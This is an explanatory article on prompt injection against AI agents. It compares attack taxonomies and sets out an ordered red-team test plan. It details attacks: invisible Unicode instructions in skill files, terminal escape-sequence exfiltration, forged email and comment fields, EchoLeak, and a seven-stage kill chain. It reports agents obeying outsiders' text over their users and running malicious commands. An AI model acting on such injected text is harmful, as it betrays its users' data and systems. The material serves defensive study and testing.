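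For the skill attack, Rehberger copied a legitimate skill on security practices from OpenAI's curated collection and added an instruction to the copy in invisible Unicode characters. A person who opened the file would see only the original text. When he used the skill in Claude Code, the agent followed the hidden instruction and ran a command, automatically approved in this demonstration, that downloaded and executed a script. By 10 February 2026 Claude Code was consistently detecting the characters and refusing, although Rehberger found no such protection for skills on Anthropic's website. He also scanned OpenAI's collection and OpenClaw's public one, and found invisible characters but nothing that looked like a malicious instruction.

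Here the source is trusted and the text is hidden, so restrictions on untrusted content and a careful reading of the file both fail. Chang and colleagues nonetheless label the instruction readable, because a reviewer can understand it once a tool makes the characters visible. Scanning for the characters before installing the skill would therefore be an easy defence. *When Skills Lie* (2026) reports a related test with instructions in an HTML comment, which disappears when a program displays the skill as a formatted page. The comment influenced the models, but they stopped making the malicious tool calls and reported the suspicious text when the operator's instructions forbade sensitive actions.

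In the third case, a user asks a command-line assistant about one customer in a spreadsheet. A cell contains an injected instruction that applies only to questions about that customer. It makes the model collect information from other rows and put it in the answer as an ANSI escape sequence, a string of control characters that terminals treat as a command and do not display. Apple's Terminal responded by looking up a domain name that contained the stolen data, which sent the data to whoever ran the domain.

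The agent called no tool to send anything, so Chang and colleagues classify the attack as changing only content. A defence that monitored tool calls would have had nothing to block. Rehberger described the underlying weakness in 2024, in Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa*, where he credited David Leadbeater with discovering the lookup behaviour. He recommended that developers treat model output as untrusted and convert control characters to harmless visible text before printing it. Security Arsenal's *macOS Terminal ANSI Escape Code DNS Exfiltration* (2026), a security vendor's post from July, reports that Apple has changed Terminal's behaviour, which protects users who install the update. Other programs that print model output still need to convert control characters.

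### Agent data injection

In all three cases the attacker wrote an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes attacks that can work without an instruction. The attacker falsifies a fact that the agent relies on, such as who sent an email, and the agent then continues with the user's task.

Suppose the user tells the email assistant to send the meeting notes to the address in Alice's latest email. A stranger sends the user an email whose body includes text formatted like a second email, which lists Alice as the sender and contains the stranger's address. The mail program treats all of this as one email, but the model may interpret it as two and send the notes to the stranger.

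Choi and colleagues divide what an agent reads into instructions I, trusted data T and untrusted data U. Trusted data comes from the tools themselves, such as the sender field that the mail service fills in. Untrusted data is anything an outsider can write, such as the body. In both kinds of attack the attacker puts a text A into U. An instruction injection succeeds when the model responds roughly as if A had been part of the instructions:

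LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I + A, (T, U)).

A data injection succeeds when the model responds roughly as if A had been part of the trusted data:

LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I, (T + A, U)).

The attack exploits the punctuation that separates one field or message from the next. A conventional program follows exact rules about which quotation marks and brackets count as separators, but a language model has no such rules and can mistake plain text for a separator. In tests on GPT-5.2, fake messages with dollar signs in place of quotation marks still succeeded in 38.8% of cases, close to the 41.8% for a more faithful imitation. The overall structure mattered more. Across six models, complete fake entries succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for loose fake fields.

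Choi and colleagues then attacked working products in three ways:

- **A button's identifier.** Web agents often receive a page as a list of numbered elements. A product review can contain a fake "Read More" button with the number of the real "Buy Now" button. The model chooses to read more reviews, and the program looks up the number and places an order. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser.
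- **An author's name.** A user asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended. A stranger's comment includes what looks like a separate comment from the maintainer, with a malicious command as the fix. This worked on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.
- **A record of past actions.** A pull request's description imitates the result of a code inspection that never took place. The same three coding agents accepted harmless code in the fake result as the code under review, and moved to merge the real, malicious code.

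Most of these products asked the user for confirmation, but the requests gave little help. Claude in Chrome did not identify the element it was about to click. The coding agents gave reasons, but these were based on the forged facts and looked sensible.

Choi and colleagues tested defences using GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo. With no added defence, 49.1% of 108 data injections succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 instruction injections. This probably exaggerates the difference, because the data injections were new, while the instruction injections were AgentDojo's existing ones, which developers have had time to train against. Even so, 49.1% is far above the highest success rate in Dziemian and colleagues' public competition, where people could invent their own attacks.

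Defences that look for instructions missed most of the data injections. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a detector, flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections. AlignmentCheck, which asks a model whether the agent's actions match the user's request, allowed 94 of the 108 data injections, which is unsurprising because the actions generally did match. It referred the other 14 to a human, but gave the right reason only once.

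| Defence | Data injections that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which restricts the agent's actions by policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL in strict mode, which tracks where data came from | 0% | 36.5% |

With random tags, an attacker cannot forge a field without guessing its tag. OpenAI's Atlas browser already used random identifiers for page elements, and the button attack failed against it. Tags do not help when the agent processes a whole list, for instance by adding up transactions that include a fake one.

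CaMeL's strict mode is an example of information-flow control. The program labels the address as coming from the body of a stranger's email, and that label does not change when the model attributes the address to Alice. This protection depends on keeping every label. CaMeL's normal mode lost some labels when a model extracted values from an email, and 23.1% of attacks succeeded. Choi and colleagues attribute this to a bug, which they reported. Strict mode stopped every attack, but it completed little more than a third of ordinary tasks, so not many people would use it.

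The six models in these tests date from the second half of 2025. In his post *Agent Data Injection*, Choi says the button attack also works on the later Claude Opus 4.8. He told The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attacks were valid, but that he knew of no shipped or planned fix. The outlet found no public report of anyone using the technique outside research. An attacker has to know the format in which the agent receives its data, which is easy to find for software that runs on the attacker's own computer. For formats that exist only on a vendor's servers, Choi's team had to jailbreak the model to reveal them.

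### Is a false fact a prompt injection?

Choi and colleagues call their attack a new category of indirect prompt injection. It does not meet the narrow definition, which requires a model to obey an outsider's text as an instruction, because the agent may be following only the user's instruction. The nine distinctions also fit the attack poorly, because Chang and colleagues define each of them in terms of an injected instruction.

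Damianakis and Psounis's broader definition covers this forgery, since the planted text makes the response depart from what the user meant. The forgery also has the same underlying cause as other injections, a single context with no enforced boundaries. PIAtlas includes a fake tool result among its examples of structural spoofing, so part of the construction was already familiar. Choi and colleagues add evidence that the forgery can work without an instruction, and that defences against instructions then miss it.

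The broad definition needs a limit, or it would cover every lie that an agent repeats. A seller who invents a good review deceives people and agents alike, but the agent still treats it as a review. Choi and colleagues draw a similar line. They distinguish their attack from hiding invented experience in a CV to influence automated screening, because there the model still treats the text as part of the CV. It seems reasonable to count a false fact as prompt injection when the attack depends on the model mistaking where the text came from. Test results should list false-fact injections separately, since a defence can stop nearly all instruction injections and miss half of the false-fact ones.

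Some attacks combine a false fact with a request. *MobileProbe* (2026), a study of agents that operate phone apps, includes an email that falsely says the sender's contact number has changed and asks for an extra confirmation by text message. The agent replies to the email as the user wanted, but also texts the meeting time to the attacker's number. This is an instruction injection that includes a false fact, because the leak happened when the agent acted on a request its user had never made. In another case from the study, a fake dialog box inside an app suggests an extra keyword for a content filter, and the agent adds it. This is closer to data injection, because the agent treats an outsider's text as part of the app.

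## Why are there so many taxonomies, and which should a red team use?

Published taxonomies of prompt injection differ largely because they sort attacks by different properties. Suppose a stranger attacks an AI assistant by email. Different taxonomies could correctly classify the same email by how it is built (it imitates a note from the operator), how it arrived (in the inbox), what the stranger wants (the meeting notes), how he found wording that works (by hand or with a search program), or which stage of a longer attack it serves (getting the data out).

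### What 44 schemes sort by

Damianakis and Psounis collected the taxonomies, standards and label sets for prompt injection and jailbreaking that they could find from 2022 to September 2026, and copied the categories from 44 of them word for word. Of the 1,488 categories, 779 match at least one of the six PIAtlas classes, so they concern how an attack is constructed, at least in part. The other 709 concern something else, such as delivery, the attacker's goal, the search method, the stage of the attack or the model access an attacker needs.

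Many schemes mix these questions, so some attacks don't fit properly into any class. In 2024, Rossi and colleagues divided injections into six direct classes and four indirect ones. The direct classes, which include obfuscation, describe how the text is built, while the indirect classes mostly describe delivery. An encoded instruction in an email is indirect, but none of the indirect classes covers encoding.

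Schemes designed to answer the same question can still differ in their level of detail. The HackAPrompt competition's taxonomy lists 29 techniques, while the formal scheme Open-Prompt-Injection has five attack types. Zeng and colleagues distinguish 40 ways of persuading a model, all of which fall within PIAtlas's social engineering class.

Taxonomies can also use the same term for different things. In the LLMail-Inject competition, "social engineering" meant an email that looks like ordinary mail to a human reader. PIAtlas classifies addressing the human reader as instruction manipulation and uses "social engineering" only for giving the model a reason to comply. Two reports on the share of attacks that use social engineering may therefore have counted different things.

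The split between 779 and 709 is a rough guide at best. Damianakis and Psounis did the sorting themselves, to show that the field lacked a scheme like theirs. Schemes with more categories count for more in the total, and at least six cover only jailbreaks.

Structural spoofing, such as forging a message from the operator, appears in about three-quarters of the labelled LLMail-Inject templates. Only eight of the 29 schemes in the main comparison have a category for it. OWASP's and NIST's do not, so a red team could work through either list without ever trying it.

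### How four widely used schemes divide the subject

OWASP published the third version of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 4 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the list's first entry, LLM01, covers any input, even from a legitimate user, that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. This is broader than most researchers' definitions, which require an attacker.

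As Damianakis and Psounis describe it, the entry sorts injections along three lines:

- delivery surface: direct input, retrieved content, tool output, the connection to a tool, or persistent memory
- propagation: a single shot, a multi-step attack, persistence across sessions, or copying from agent to agent
- encoding: plain text, Base64 or similar, invisible Unicode, a language with little training data, or a medium such as images

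These values allow 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 combinations, but a tester could cover all 100 with the same undisguised command, because the entry has no categories for persuasion, invented scenarios or forced reply formats.

OWASP also has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, dated 9 December 2025 in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide from the security vendor Cycode. The list covers what can go wrong with an agent, whatever the cause. Injection fits most directly under the first entry, Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), but it can also lead to other entries, such as memory poisoning and unexpected code execution, both named in FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Damianakis and Psounis left the list out of the 44 because it classifies risks rather than attack text.

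**MITRE ATLAS.** MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each step, such as getting data out. Prompt injection is one technique, AML.T0051, with direct, indirect and triggered variants. Poisoning an agent's memory, discovering its hidden instructions and extracting data through its tools are separate techniques. An analyst can therefore write up an incident as a series of numbered steps. Only three of the techniques for language models and agents describe how an attacker constructs the text, although the entry on jailbreaking also lists strategies.

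The 2025 edition of **NIST AI 100-2**, a report from the US standards agency, classifies attacks by what the attacker wants and controls. For generative AI, the objectives are to make the system unavailable, corrupt its output, compromise privacy or enable misuse. The attacker may be able to query the model, or to control a resource it reads, its training data or the model itself. The stranger who wants the meeting notes controls a resource, the email, and aims to compromise privacy. If he asked for a false summary instead, his objective would be to corrupt the output, even if the rest of the message stayed the same.

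The February 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues sorts attacks by how the attacker produced the text. It classes 23 of the 37 attack papers as heuristic, of which 16 use hand-written templates, four use special encodings and three have a language model write the attacks. The other 14 use optimisation. The survey also records each attack's route, victim, goal and visibility, and the access it requires. In 28 of the papers, the attacker needs no access to the model's internals.

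The division matters because, as Wang and colleagues warn, developers still evaluate defences mainly against heuristic templates. A defence may look strong only because nobody has tested it against an optimiser. The figures are counts of papers rather than attacks, and the selection of papers ended in October 2025.

### EchoLeak in six schemes

In June 2025 the security firm Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email. The victim did not have to click anything, because Copilot retrieved the email automatically.

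According to Damianakis and Psounis's summary of the disclosure, the attack got past three controls. Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email, which addressed its instructions to the human recipient, presented them as routine steps and never mentioned AI. The email also asked, "for compliance", that nobody mention it. Copilot's reply then included an image whose web address contained the data. The system removed suspicious links but missed this one because of the address's format. Finally, the request for the image went through a site that Microsoft had approved, so the data got out.

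The table shows what each scheme captures. Damianakis and Psounis supplied the PIAtlas labels, and Fidelis Security, a vendor, calls EchoLeak the clearest example of ASI01. The other rows are inferences from the schemes' categories, and the schemes' publishers might label the incident differently.

| Scheme | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| PIAtlas | Instruction manipulation (routine steps addressed to a person) and social engineering (the compliance excuse) | The automatic retrieval and the image that carried the data |
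| OWASP LLM01 | Retrieved content, single shot, plain text | The wording that got past the classifier |
| OWASP agentic list | Agent Goal Hijack | The wording and the route by which the data left |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, followed by a technique for getting data out | The wording |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Compromise of privacy by someone who controls a resource | The wording and the failure of each control |
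| Wang and colleagues | Hand-written, indirect, aimed at confidentiality, no access to the model's internals | The route by which the data left |

The omissions would affect what a team did next. A team with only the PIAtlas labels might retrain the classifier to recognise instructions addressed to people, but leave the image route open to the next email that got past it. If it had only the NIST entry, it would know that private data had leaked through a resource the attacker controlled, but not why the classifier had missed the email.

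### Matching the scheme to the job

To plan test coverage, a red team needs to classify attacks by at least their construction and delivery. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that security teams use OWASP's list as a coverage checklist. The list works for covering the whole range of risks, but prompt injection is only one of its ten entries. Crossing the six PIAtlas classes with OWASP's five delivery surfaces gives 30 combinations, few enough to test individually. An email assistant without stored memory has one fewer surface and needs only 24. The team should then repeat the tests with different requests, since an agent that refuses to send the notes may still falsify a summary. It should also give part of its budget to an optimiser.

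Using a public benchmark does not ensure this coverage. Damianakis and Psounis found that four benchmarks often used to evaluate defences (AgentDojo, InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench and AgentDyn) each use only two to four of the six classes, and none includes an invented scenario. A good score on one of them therefore does not show how an assistant would respond to an email claiming that the assistant is in a test environment.

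A team choosing defences needs a different scheme, one that shows what each defence can inspect and where it can intervene. Chang and colleagues selected their nine distinctions on that basis. The survey by Wang and colleagues also helps because it sorts defences by whether they act on the text, the model or the agent's actions. PIAtlas is useful for improving a detector or a training set, but much less so for setting limits on permissions, which should hold however the attacker words the email. OWASP recommends designing the surrounding system on the assumption that an injection will eventually succeed. The NIST questions about what an attacker wants and controls are a better starting point for that design than a list of phrasings.

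In a report to management, the OWASP entry is probably the best label, because managers are more likely to have heard of LLM01 than of structural spoofing. SC Media, in an article produced with OWASP's project, reports that OWASP has mapped its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, so a company can add a finding to its existing risk records. But OWASP ranked prompt injection first based on practitioners' judgement, not incident counts, and "LLM01: passed" could mean that someone tried one sentence in one email. The report should also state how many constructions and delivery routes the team tested.

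ATLAS works well for comparing incidents because its numbered steps show where two attacks diverge. The labels PIAtlas gives to different incidents are too similar for this. Damianakis and Psounis classified 13 incidents disclosed between 2024 and 2026, and found that all 13 used instruction manipulation and none used more than three classes. The ingenuity in many of them was in the delivery, such as a comment hidden from human reviewers or an image that carried data out. A scheme based on attack stages, such as the seven-stage "promptware kill chain", can also show these differences.

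### Does a list blind testers to new attacks?

Any fixed list directs testers towards attacks that somebody has already described. A team that must cover 30 categories will spend its time on those, and management may take full coverage as proof of safety, even though real attackers have no reason to stay within the list.

Some evidence supports this worry. The LLMail-Inject competitors, who could adapt to the defences, used structural spoofing in 76% of their templates, compared with 35% in curated benchmarks. The difference was even wider for obfuscation. These figures come from a single competition, but the gaps are large. The data injections that Choi and colleagues described pose a harder problem, because a tester whose list contained only kinds of instruction would not have looked for them.

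Damianakis and Psounis reply, in effect, that testers without a list are also limited in what they try. Testers who make small changes to known attacks stay close to those attacks, whereas a list at least shows which kinds of attack nobody has tried. The benchmark gaps support this, since nobody noticed them until someone counted the templates by class. Damianakis and Psounis also treat their list as open to revision, and recommend that every benchmark include attacks by people who can adapt to a live defence.

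The reply is sound, but it does not show that a taxonomy helps testers find more attacks. In preliminary experiments, Damianakis and Psounis had a language model use PIAtlas to refine AgentDojo's injections against models including GPT-6 Sol. The attacking model's success rate per attempt fell within the range reported for GPT-Red, another automated attacker. They have not published a comparison with the same search run without the taxonomy, so it is unknown how much PIAtlas contributed.

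A red team can reduce the risk by treating the grid as a minimum and giving some testers a goal but no list. It can classify their successful attacks afterwards. Attacks that fit only the default class, or no class, are worth examining closely, because a new kind of attack would probably appear there first.

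## In what order do red-teamers run the attacks?

A grid of constructions and delivery routes lists what a red team can test, but not in what order. The order matters mainly when the team wants to know which defence to repair, and not just whether someone can break the assistant.

A careful tester starts with an inbox that contains no injection, adds an email with a plain one, and then changes one property of that email at a time. When a new failure appears, the property that changed is the likely cause. If the tester's first email instead came from a colleague's account, contained an instruction in Base64, and asked for a small change to the assistant's summary, a successful attack could be due to the sender, the encoding or the request.

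Layered defences make the cause harder to find. Microsoft (2025) describes its protection against indirect injection as defence in depth, which means using several layers so that one can catch what another misses. From the outside, a blocked attack looks the same whichever layer blocked it. Let m be the share of malicious emails that the detector misses, c the share of those that the model obeys, and b the share of the resulting tool calls that the program lets through. Then

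attack success rate = m × c × b.

An attack success rate of 2% could mean that the detector misses 2% of the emails and the other layers stop nothing, or that the detector misses everything and the model obeys 2% of what it reads. An attacker who learns to evade the detector would raise the rate to 100% in the first system but leave it at 2% in the second.

To separate the three numbers, the tester needs a log of what each layer did and sometimes has to test a layer alone. OWASP's guide *AI security testing* recommends sending forged tool calls straight to the access controls, without going through the model. A rule that exists only in the operator's written instructions will not stop such a call. The log should also show when each layer reacted. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports an attack by the security firm Salt Labs in which the AI agent Manus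 ran code from an email and only then warned the user. The attack no longer works.

### Seven parts to swap

McHugh (2026) writes in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* that security analysts describe a conventional exploit by its parts but usually quote a prompt injection whole. He proposes dividing an injection into seven parts. The delivery vector and the return channel belong to the surrounding system, and the other five belong to the text.

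| Part | What it does | In the plain inbox attack | A possible swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Makes the content look ordinary | A note about last week's meeting | An invoice |
| Delivery vector | Gets the text to the model | Indirect, by email | Indirect, by calendar invitation |
| Concealment | Hides or disguises the instruction | None | The instruction sits in an attachment's metadata |
| Context-break | Makes the model treat what follows as a new instruction | None | A line that presents the summary as finished |
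| Privilege escalation | Gets past a refusal, or misuses access the agent already has | Misuse of the assistant's permission to send mail | A role-play meant to weaken the model's refusals |
| Payload | States what the attacker wants | Send the meeting notes | Leave a message out of the summary |
| Return channel | Carries the result to the attacker | An email to the stranger | A web request for an image |

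McHugh uses "payload" for the request alone, not the whole injected text. His terms "concealment", "context-break" and "privilege escalation" cover much of what PIAtlas calls "construction". But his "concealment" also includes hiding text from people, which PIAtlas treats as "delivery".

A tester can hold the request fixed and swap one of the other parts. Under this model, fifty paraphrases of the plain email are fifty trials of one technique if the parts stay the same. The parts can overlap, however. McHugh notes that a switch into another language can both disguise an instruction and mark a break from the text before it.

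The carrier can also determine whether the agent reads the attack at all. In EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the email repeated its instructions under many different headings so that Copilot would retrieve it for more kinds of question. If a test email never enters the context, testers learn nothing about the defences from its failure. For systems that retrieve documents, OWASP therefore advises testers to confirm that the system retrieves the planted document before they check whether the model acts on it.

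McHugh's model describes attacks, and he has not tested whether it predicts which ones succeed. He lists measuring the link between parts and success rates as future work.

### Mapping the assistant

Published guides advise red-teamers to analyse the system before the first attack. OWASP (2025), in its announcement of the GenAI Red Teaming Guide, tells readers to work out which threats apply to their system before turning to the testing techniques. Lynch and Harang (2025), two members of NVIDIA's security staff, reduce the task to three questions in their talk *From Prompts to Pwns*: which inputs an attacker can control, what processes them, and what tool acts on the result. For the email assistant, the answers are the inbox, the model and the sending tool. A similar example from Microsoft's red team, which Willison quotes, also specifies an attacker, a scammer who wants a mail-summarising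 assistant to output a malicious link.

Lynch and Harang also grade agents by how far a tester can predict the flow of data. In a fixed chain of calls, the tester knows the whole route in advance. Once an agent can loop, the number of possible routes grows exponentially. The email assistant loops, so nobody can test every route through it. A better approach is to choose a rule that should hold on every route, such as never mailing anything to an address taken from a stranger's message, and then look for a route that breaks it.

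### A worked sequence

The sequence below is an illustration derived from the taxonomies of McHugh, Chang and colleagues, and Damianakis and Psounis. It is not a published procedure. The tester uses a separate mailbox with invented meeting notes, and the user asks for a summary in every attack run. The assistant has four defences:

- a detector that inspects incoming mail
- a model trained to rank instructions
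- a rule that prevents outside mail from triggering a send
- a confirmation prompt before any email leaves

The third through sixth runs all use variations of the plain email from the second run. The third, fourth and sixth change one thing about it, and the fifth changes three. The tester repeats every run because the model's output varies.

1. **No injection.** The inbox holds only ordinary mail, including a message that asks the user to bring printed copies to a meeting. The assistant should report that request and do nothing about it. In a second clean run, the user asks the assistant to send the notes to a named partner, and the confirmation prompt should appear. These runs test whether the assistant and its defences work at all. If the sending tool is broken, every later theft will fail and the defences will look perfect. If the detector flags the message about printed copies, it needs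 a higher threshold or better training data. OWASP gives the reason for starting here: without a baseline, a tester cannot tell a control that fails under attack from one that never worked.

2. **A plain, off-topic order.** The stranger's email openly asks the assistant to send the notes to an outside address. The detector meets this email first, so if it blocks the email, the tester should switch it off in the test copy and repeat the run to learn what the model does. If the model writes the sending call, its training has failed on the easiest case. The operator could mark outside text more clearly or change the model, and should remove the sending tool from tasks that only need a summary. If the model ignores the order, that is only mildly reassuring, since developers train against orders like this one.

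3. **The same order in another construction.** The tester sends separate versions, for example one in Base64, one under a forged operator's label and one with a claim of authority. This tests whether the detector and the model's training cover more than familiar wording. An encoded version that gets through calls for decoding before inspection, a forged label for a program that strips such labels, and a false claim of authority for a check outside the context. The 2024 attack on Claude's computer-use feature shows why a refusal in the previous run proves little, because Claude refused a destructive command in plain text and ran it in encoded form. The rule against sending should hold for every version. If it fails for only one of them, it probably depends on the model's reading of the email and so is not really outside the model.

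4. **An order hidden from the human reader.** The plain sentence moves from the body of the email to an attachment's metadata, which the assistant receives and the mail program does not display. The defences under test are human review and the detector's access to the text. If the detector caught the visible sentence but misses the hidden one, it is probably inspecting a different version of the email from the one the model receives. The repair is to give both the same text, or to remove whatever the user cannot see. If the detector catches the sentence in both places, the user's view of the email matters less.

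5. **An on-topic change to content only.** The email now asks the assistant to leave another sender's message out of the summary. No email goes out, so the sending rule and the confirmation prompt have nothing to stop. The detector and the model's training are the only defences left, and the tester has to compare the summary with a correct one, because a check of the sent folder would record a pass. If the message disappears, the operator could have a separate program remove instructions from each email before the assistant reads it. Lynch and Harang suggest accepting some risk of misinformation, adding citations and educating users. A link from each point in the summary to its email would help with a false statement, but not with an omission. This run changes three of Chang and colleagues' nine distinctions at once: topic, effect and the user's task, since a summary with a message missing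 is an incorrect result. After a failure, the tester should try each change alone. The email could ask the assistant to send the stranger the summary as well (topic), to name the stranger's address in the summary as the contact for the notes (effect), or to send the notes and skip the summary (user's task).

6. **An order from a trusted source.** The plain email arrives from a colleague's account. This tests how the sending rule decides whom to trust. If a stranger's order fails and a colleague's succeeds, the rule is treating a trusted sender as permission to act. The program should also check that the user's task calls for an email, and should ask for confirmation before mail goes to a new outside address, whoever suggested it. A useful variant has the colleague forward the stranger's message. Lynch and Harang's principle is "once tainted, always untrusted", so the label on the stranger's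 text should survive forwarding.

7. **An adaptive attacker.** The tester now sees how each defence responded and may change anything. This run tests the whole system. Microsoft, in an updated list of the ways agents fail, warns that an agent which reveals its tools, or the conditions under which it asks for approval, gives an attacker much of what a blind search would have to discover. The tester should therefore try to get those details from the assistant, or simply start with them. After a success, the tester can undo the changes one at a time and see which of them the attack needed. If new wordings keep getting through, the operator should stop patching filters and reduce what the assistant can do. If nothing gets through, the result covers only the attempts this tester had the time and skill to make.

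### Forty cases, rewritten

Test cases rewritten by Chang and colleagues show how much changing an attack's properties can alter the result. The researchers paired each of the 40 user tasks in the Workspace part of AgentDojo with one randomly chosen attack. A language model then rewrote each case so that the injected instruction was conditional, on-topic and aimed only at content. An automated check of the labels accepted 35 of the rewrites at the first attempt and the other five within three attempts.

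The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, first with no added defence and then with each of four defences separately.

CaMeL uses one model to plan the task from trusted input and another to process the untrusted data. It then checks each tool call against security policies. An email should therefore be unable to add a step to the plan, though it can still distort the second model's text.

MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request masked, and compares the tool calls. If the agent tries to send the notes in both runs, the instruction to send them must have come from the inbox. MELON can miss a conditional instruction that stays inactive in the masked run, or one that changes only the content of the agent's response and may add no tool call to compare.

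The DeBERTa detector is a small model that classifies whether a text contains an injection. PromptArmor instead uses a large language model, which also removes the injected instruction and passes on the rest of the text.

None of the 40 original attacks succeeded against Luna, with or without a defence. The rewritten attacks succeeded more often. The table also includes Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that Chang and colleagues tested on the same cases.

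| Defence | Rewritten attacks that succeeded, GPT-5.6 Luna | Rewritten attacks that succeeded, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| CaMeL | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| MELON | 8 of 40 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| DeBERTa detector | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |
| PromptArmor | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |

The percentages make the differences look larger than they are. MELON's 20% and the 17.5% for no defence differ by one case, which is no evidence that MELON made things worse. The gap between no defence and the DeBERTa detector is four cases. If the three attacks that got past the detector were among the seven that worked without it, the detector changed four outcomes, all for the better. But if the detector had no effect, four chance changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight. By the same reasoning, CaMeL changed six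 outcomes, and six chance changes would all go in the same direction one time in 32.

CaMeL's result is also the most consistent. It had the fewest successful attacks with both models in the table and with GPT-4o mini, where the count fell from 18 of 40 to 2. PromptArmor also reduced the count with all three models. Forty cases are too few to say much about the other two defences.

Utility under attack varied far more. With Luna, the agent completed 11 of the 40 user tasks under CaMeL (27.5%), 16 with the DeBERTa detector (40%) and 36 with PromptArmor (90%). PromptArmor let through as many attacks as the detector, so on this evidence it is the better choice of the two. It probably preserved more tasks because it removes only the instruction, while a classifier that rejects a whole document also rejects the information the user needed. The choice between PromptArmor and CaMeL is harder, because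 CaMeL let through two fewer attacks but the agent completed 25 fewer tasks with it.

There are reasons to be cautious about the jump from 0 to 7. Chang and colleagues chose Luna partly because it had resisted every original attack, so it could hardly do better on the rewritten ones. The rewriting could also alter the user's task, the attacker's goal and the test for success, so Chang and colleagues call the shifts descriptive, not causal. Because they changed three properties together, nobody can tell which one mattered. They did write versions of one case that each changed a single property, much as an ordered test requires, but give no success rates for them.

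### How closely practice matches

OWASP's guide covers several parts of the sequence. It recommends that testers check the controls under normal conditions, attack each input surface separately, test the checks on tool calls without the model, repeat the runs and report success rates. It also recommends that they list the kinds of attack they did not test, because a gap in coverage counts as a finding.

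In the guide, however, testers start with a collection of current attacks rather than a plain order. They drop the attacks whose consequences the organisation would accept and tailor the rest to the system. They then add variations, such as synonyms, encodings and changes of format, to see whether these get past detection. This is a sensible way to find harm quickly, but OWASP's separate tests of individual layers are better for tracing a failure to its cause.

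Automated tools cover only part of the sequence. Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent, built on the company's open-source testing framework, PyRIT, has more than 20 attack strategies that a team can rerun unchanged after a repair. That suits the run with different constructions. But Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* notes that PyRIT tests how a model behaves and does not itself run an agent's tools or check that the surrounding system enforces its rules. A team that relied on PyRIT alone would learn little about the rule against sending.

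Damianakis and Psounis propose a search that is closer to an ordered test. It would try one class at a time and then the common pairs, but they have not compared it with an unguided search. Public competitions impose no such order, and entrants try whatever they think will work.

Some teams will reasonably object that this sequence leaves the most informative run until last. A real attacker does not begin with a plain order, and a team with two days may prefer to spend both on adaptive attacks. OWASP partly supports this objection, warning that resistance to simple variations mainly rules out casual attackers, which is not very reassuring when a successful attack would do serious damage. A team that only has to decide whether to release the assistant should probably start with the adaptive attacker, then undo the changes in any attack that works. This reverses the sequence but still requires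 the clean run.

Changing one property at a time also misses failures that occur only when two properties change together. A detector might decode Base64 in the body of an email and read plain text in an attachment's metadata, but fail to decode Base64 in that metadata. It would pass both single-change runs. With nine two-way distinctions, a baseline and nine single changes take 10 runs, all the pairs of changes add 36, and every combination would take 512. Chang and colleagues looked for pairs of the less common values, such as hidden and conditional, in nine benchmarks, and found that 15 of the 36 appeared in none of them. A team that has automated the first 10 runs can probably run the other 36 too, and should start with those 15, since published tests of its defences are unlikely to have covered them.

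## How does one injection grow into a multi-stage attack?

An injection that fools the model lets the attacker influence what the agent does next, and that influence can extend to later sessions and to other people's agents. Security analysts describe ordinary computer intrusions as a "kill chain", a series of steps. A defender who blocks one step can stop those that depend on it. Lockheed Martin published a version for computer networks in 2011, and *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to language models. The paper uses "promptware" to mean text, images or audio that make an application's model behave like malware.

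### The seven stages

| Stage | What it means for an agent | In the inbox example | A control that could stop it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Injected text enters the context | The assistant opens the stranger's email | A detector that removes the text first |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something that its training or its operator forbids | The email talks the assistant out of a rule against sharing notes | Training the model to rank instructions and resist jailbreaks |
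| Reconnaissance | The agent finds out, for the attacker, what it can reach | The assistant lists its folders and connected apps | Narrow permissions, which leave less to find |
| Persistence | The instructions outlast the current session | The assistant saves a rule to forward all future notes | User approval before anything enters memory |
| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | The saved rule tells the assistant to check a web page for orders | A limit on the addresses the agent may read |
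| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, apps or users | The assistant copies the instructions into its replies, which other assistants read | Tool access limited to the current step, and a check for replies that repeat incoming instructions |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | The notes leave the mailbox | Confirmation, or an information-flow rule on sending |

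Most of these controls come from Brodt and colleagues, who found no defence aimed at reconnaissance. The reconnaissance entry and the limit on addresses are inferences from how the stages work.

A human intruder studies a network before breaking in, but injected text can make an agent explore a system only after the agent has read it. This exploration is seldom necessary, because an attacker who knows the product can write the later steps in advance.

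Privilege escalation here mostly means jailbreaking, and stealing the meeting notes may not require it. McHugh uses the term more broadly, to include misuse of access the agent already has, and classifies the EchoLeak attack on Copilot mainly as this kind of misuse.

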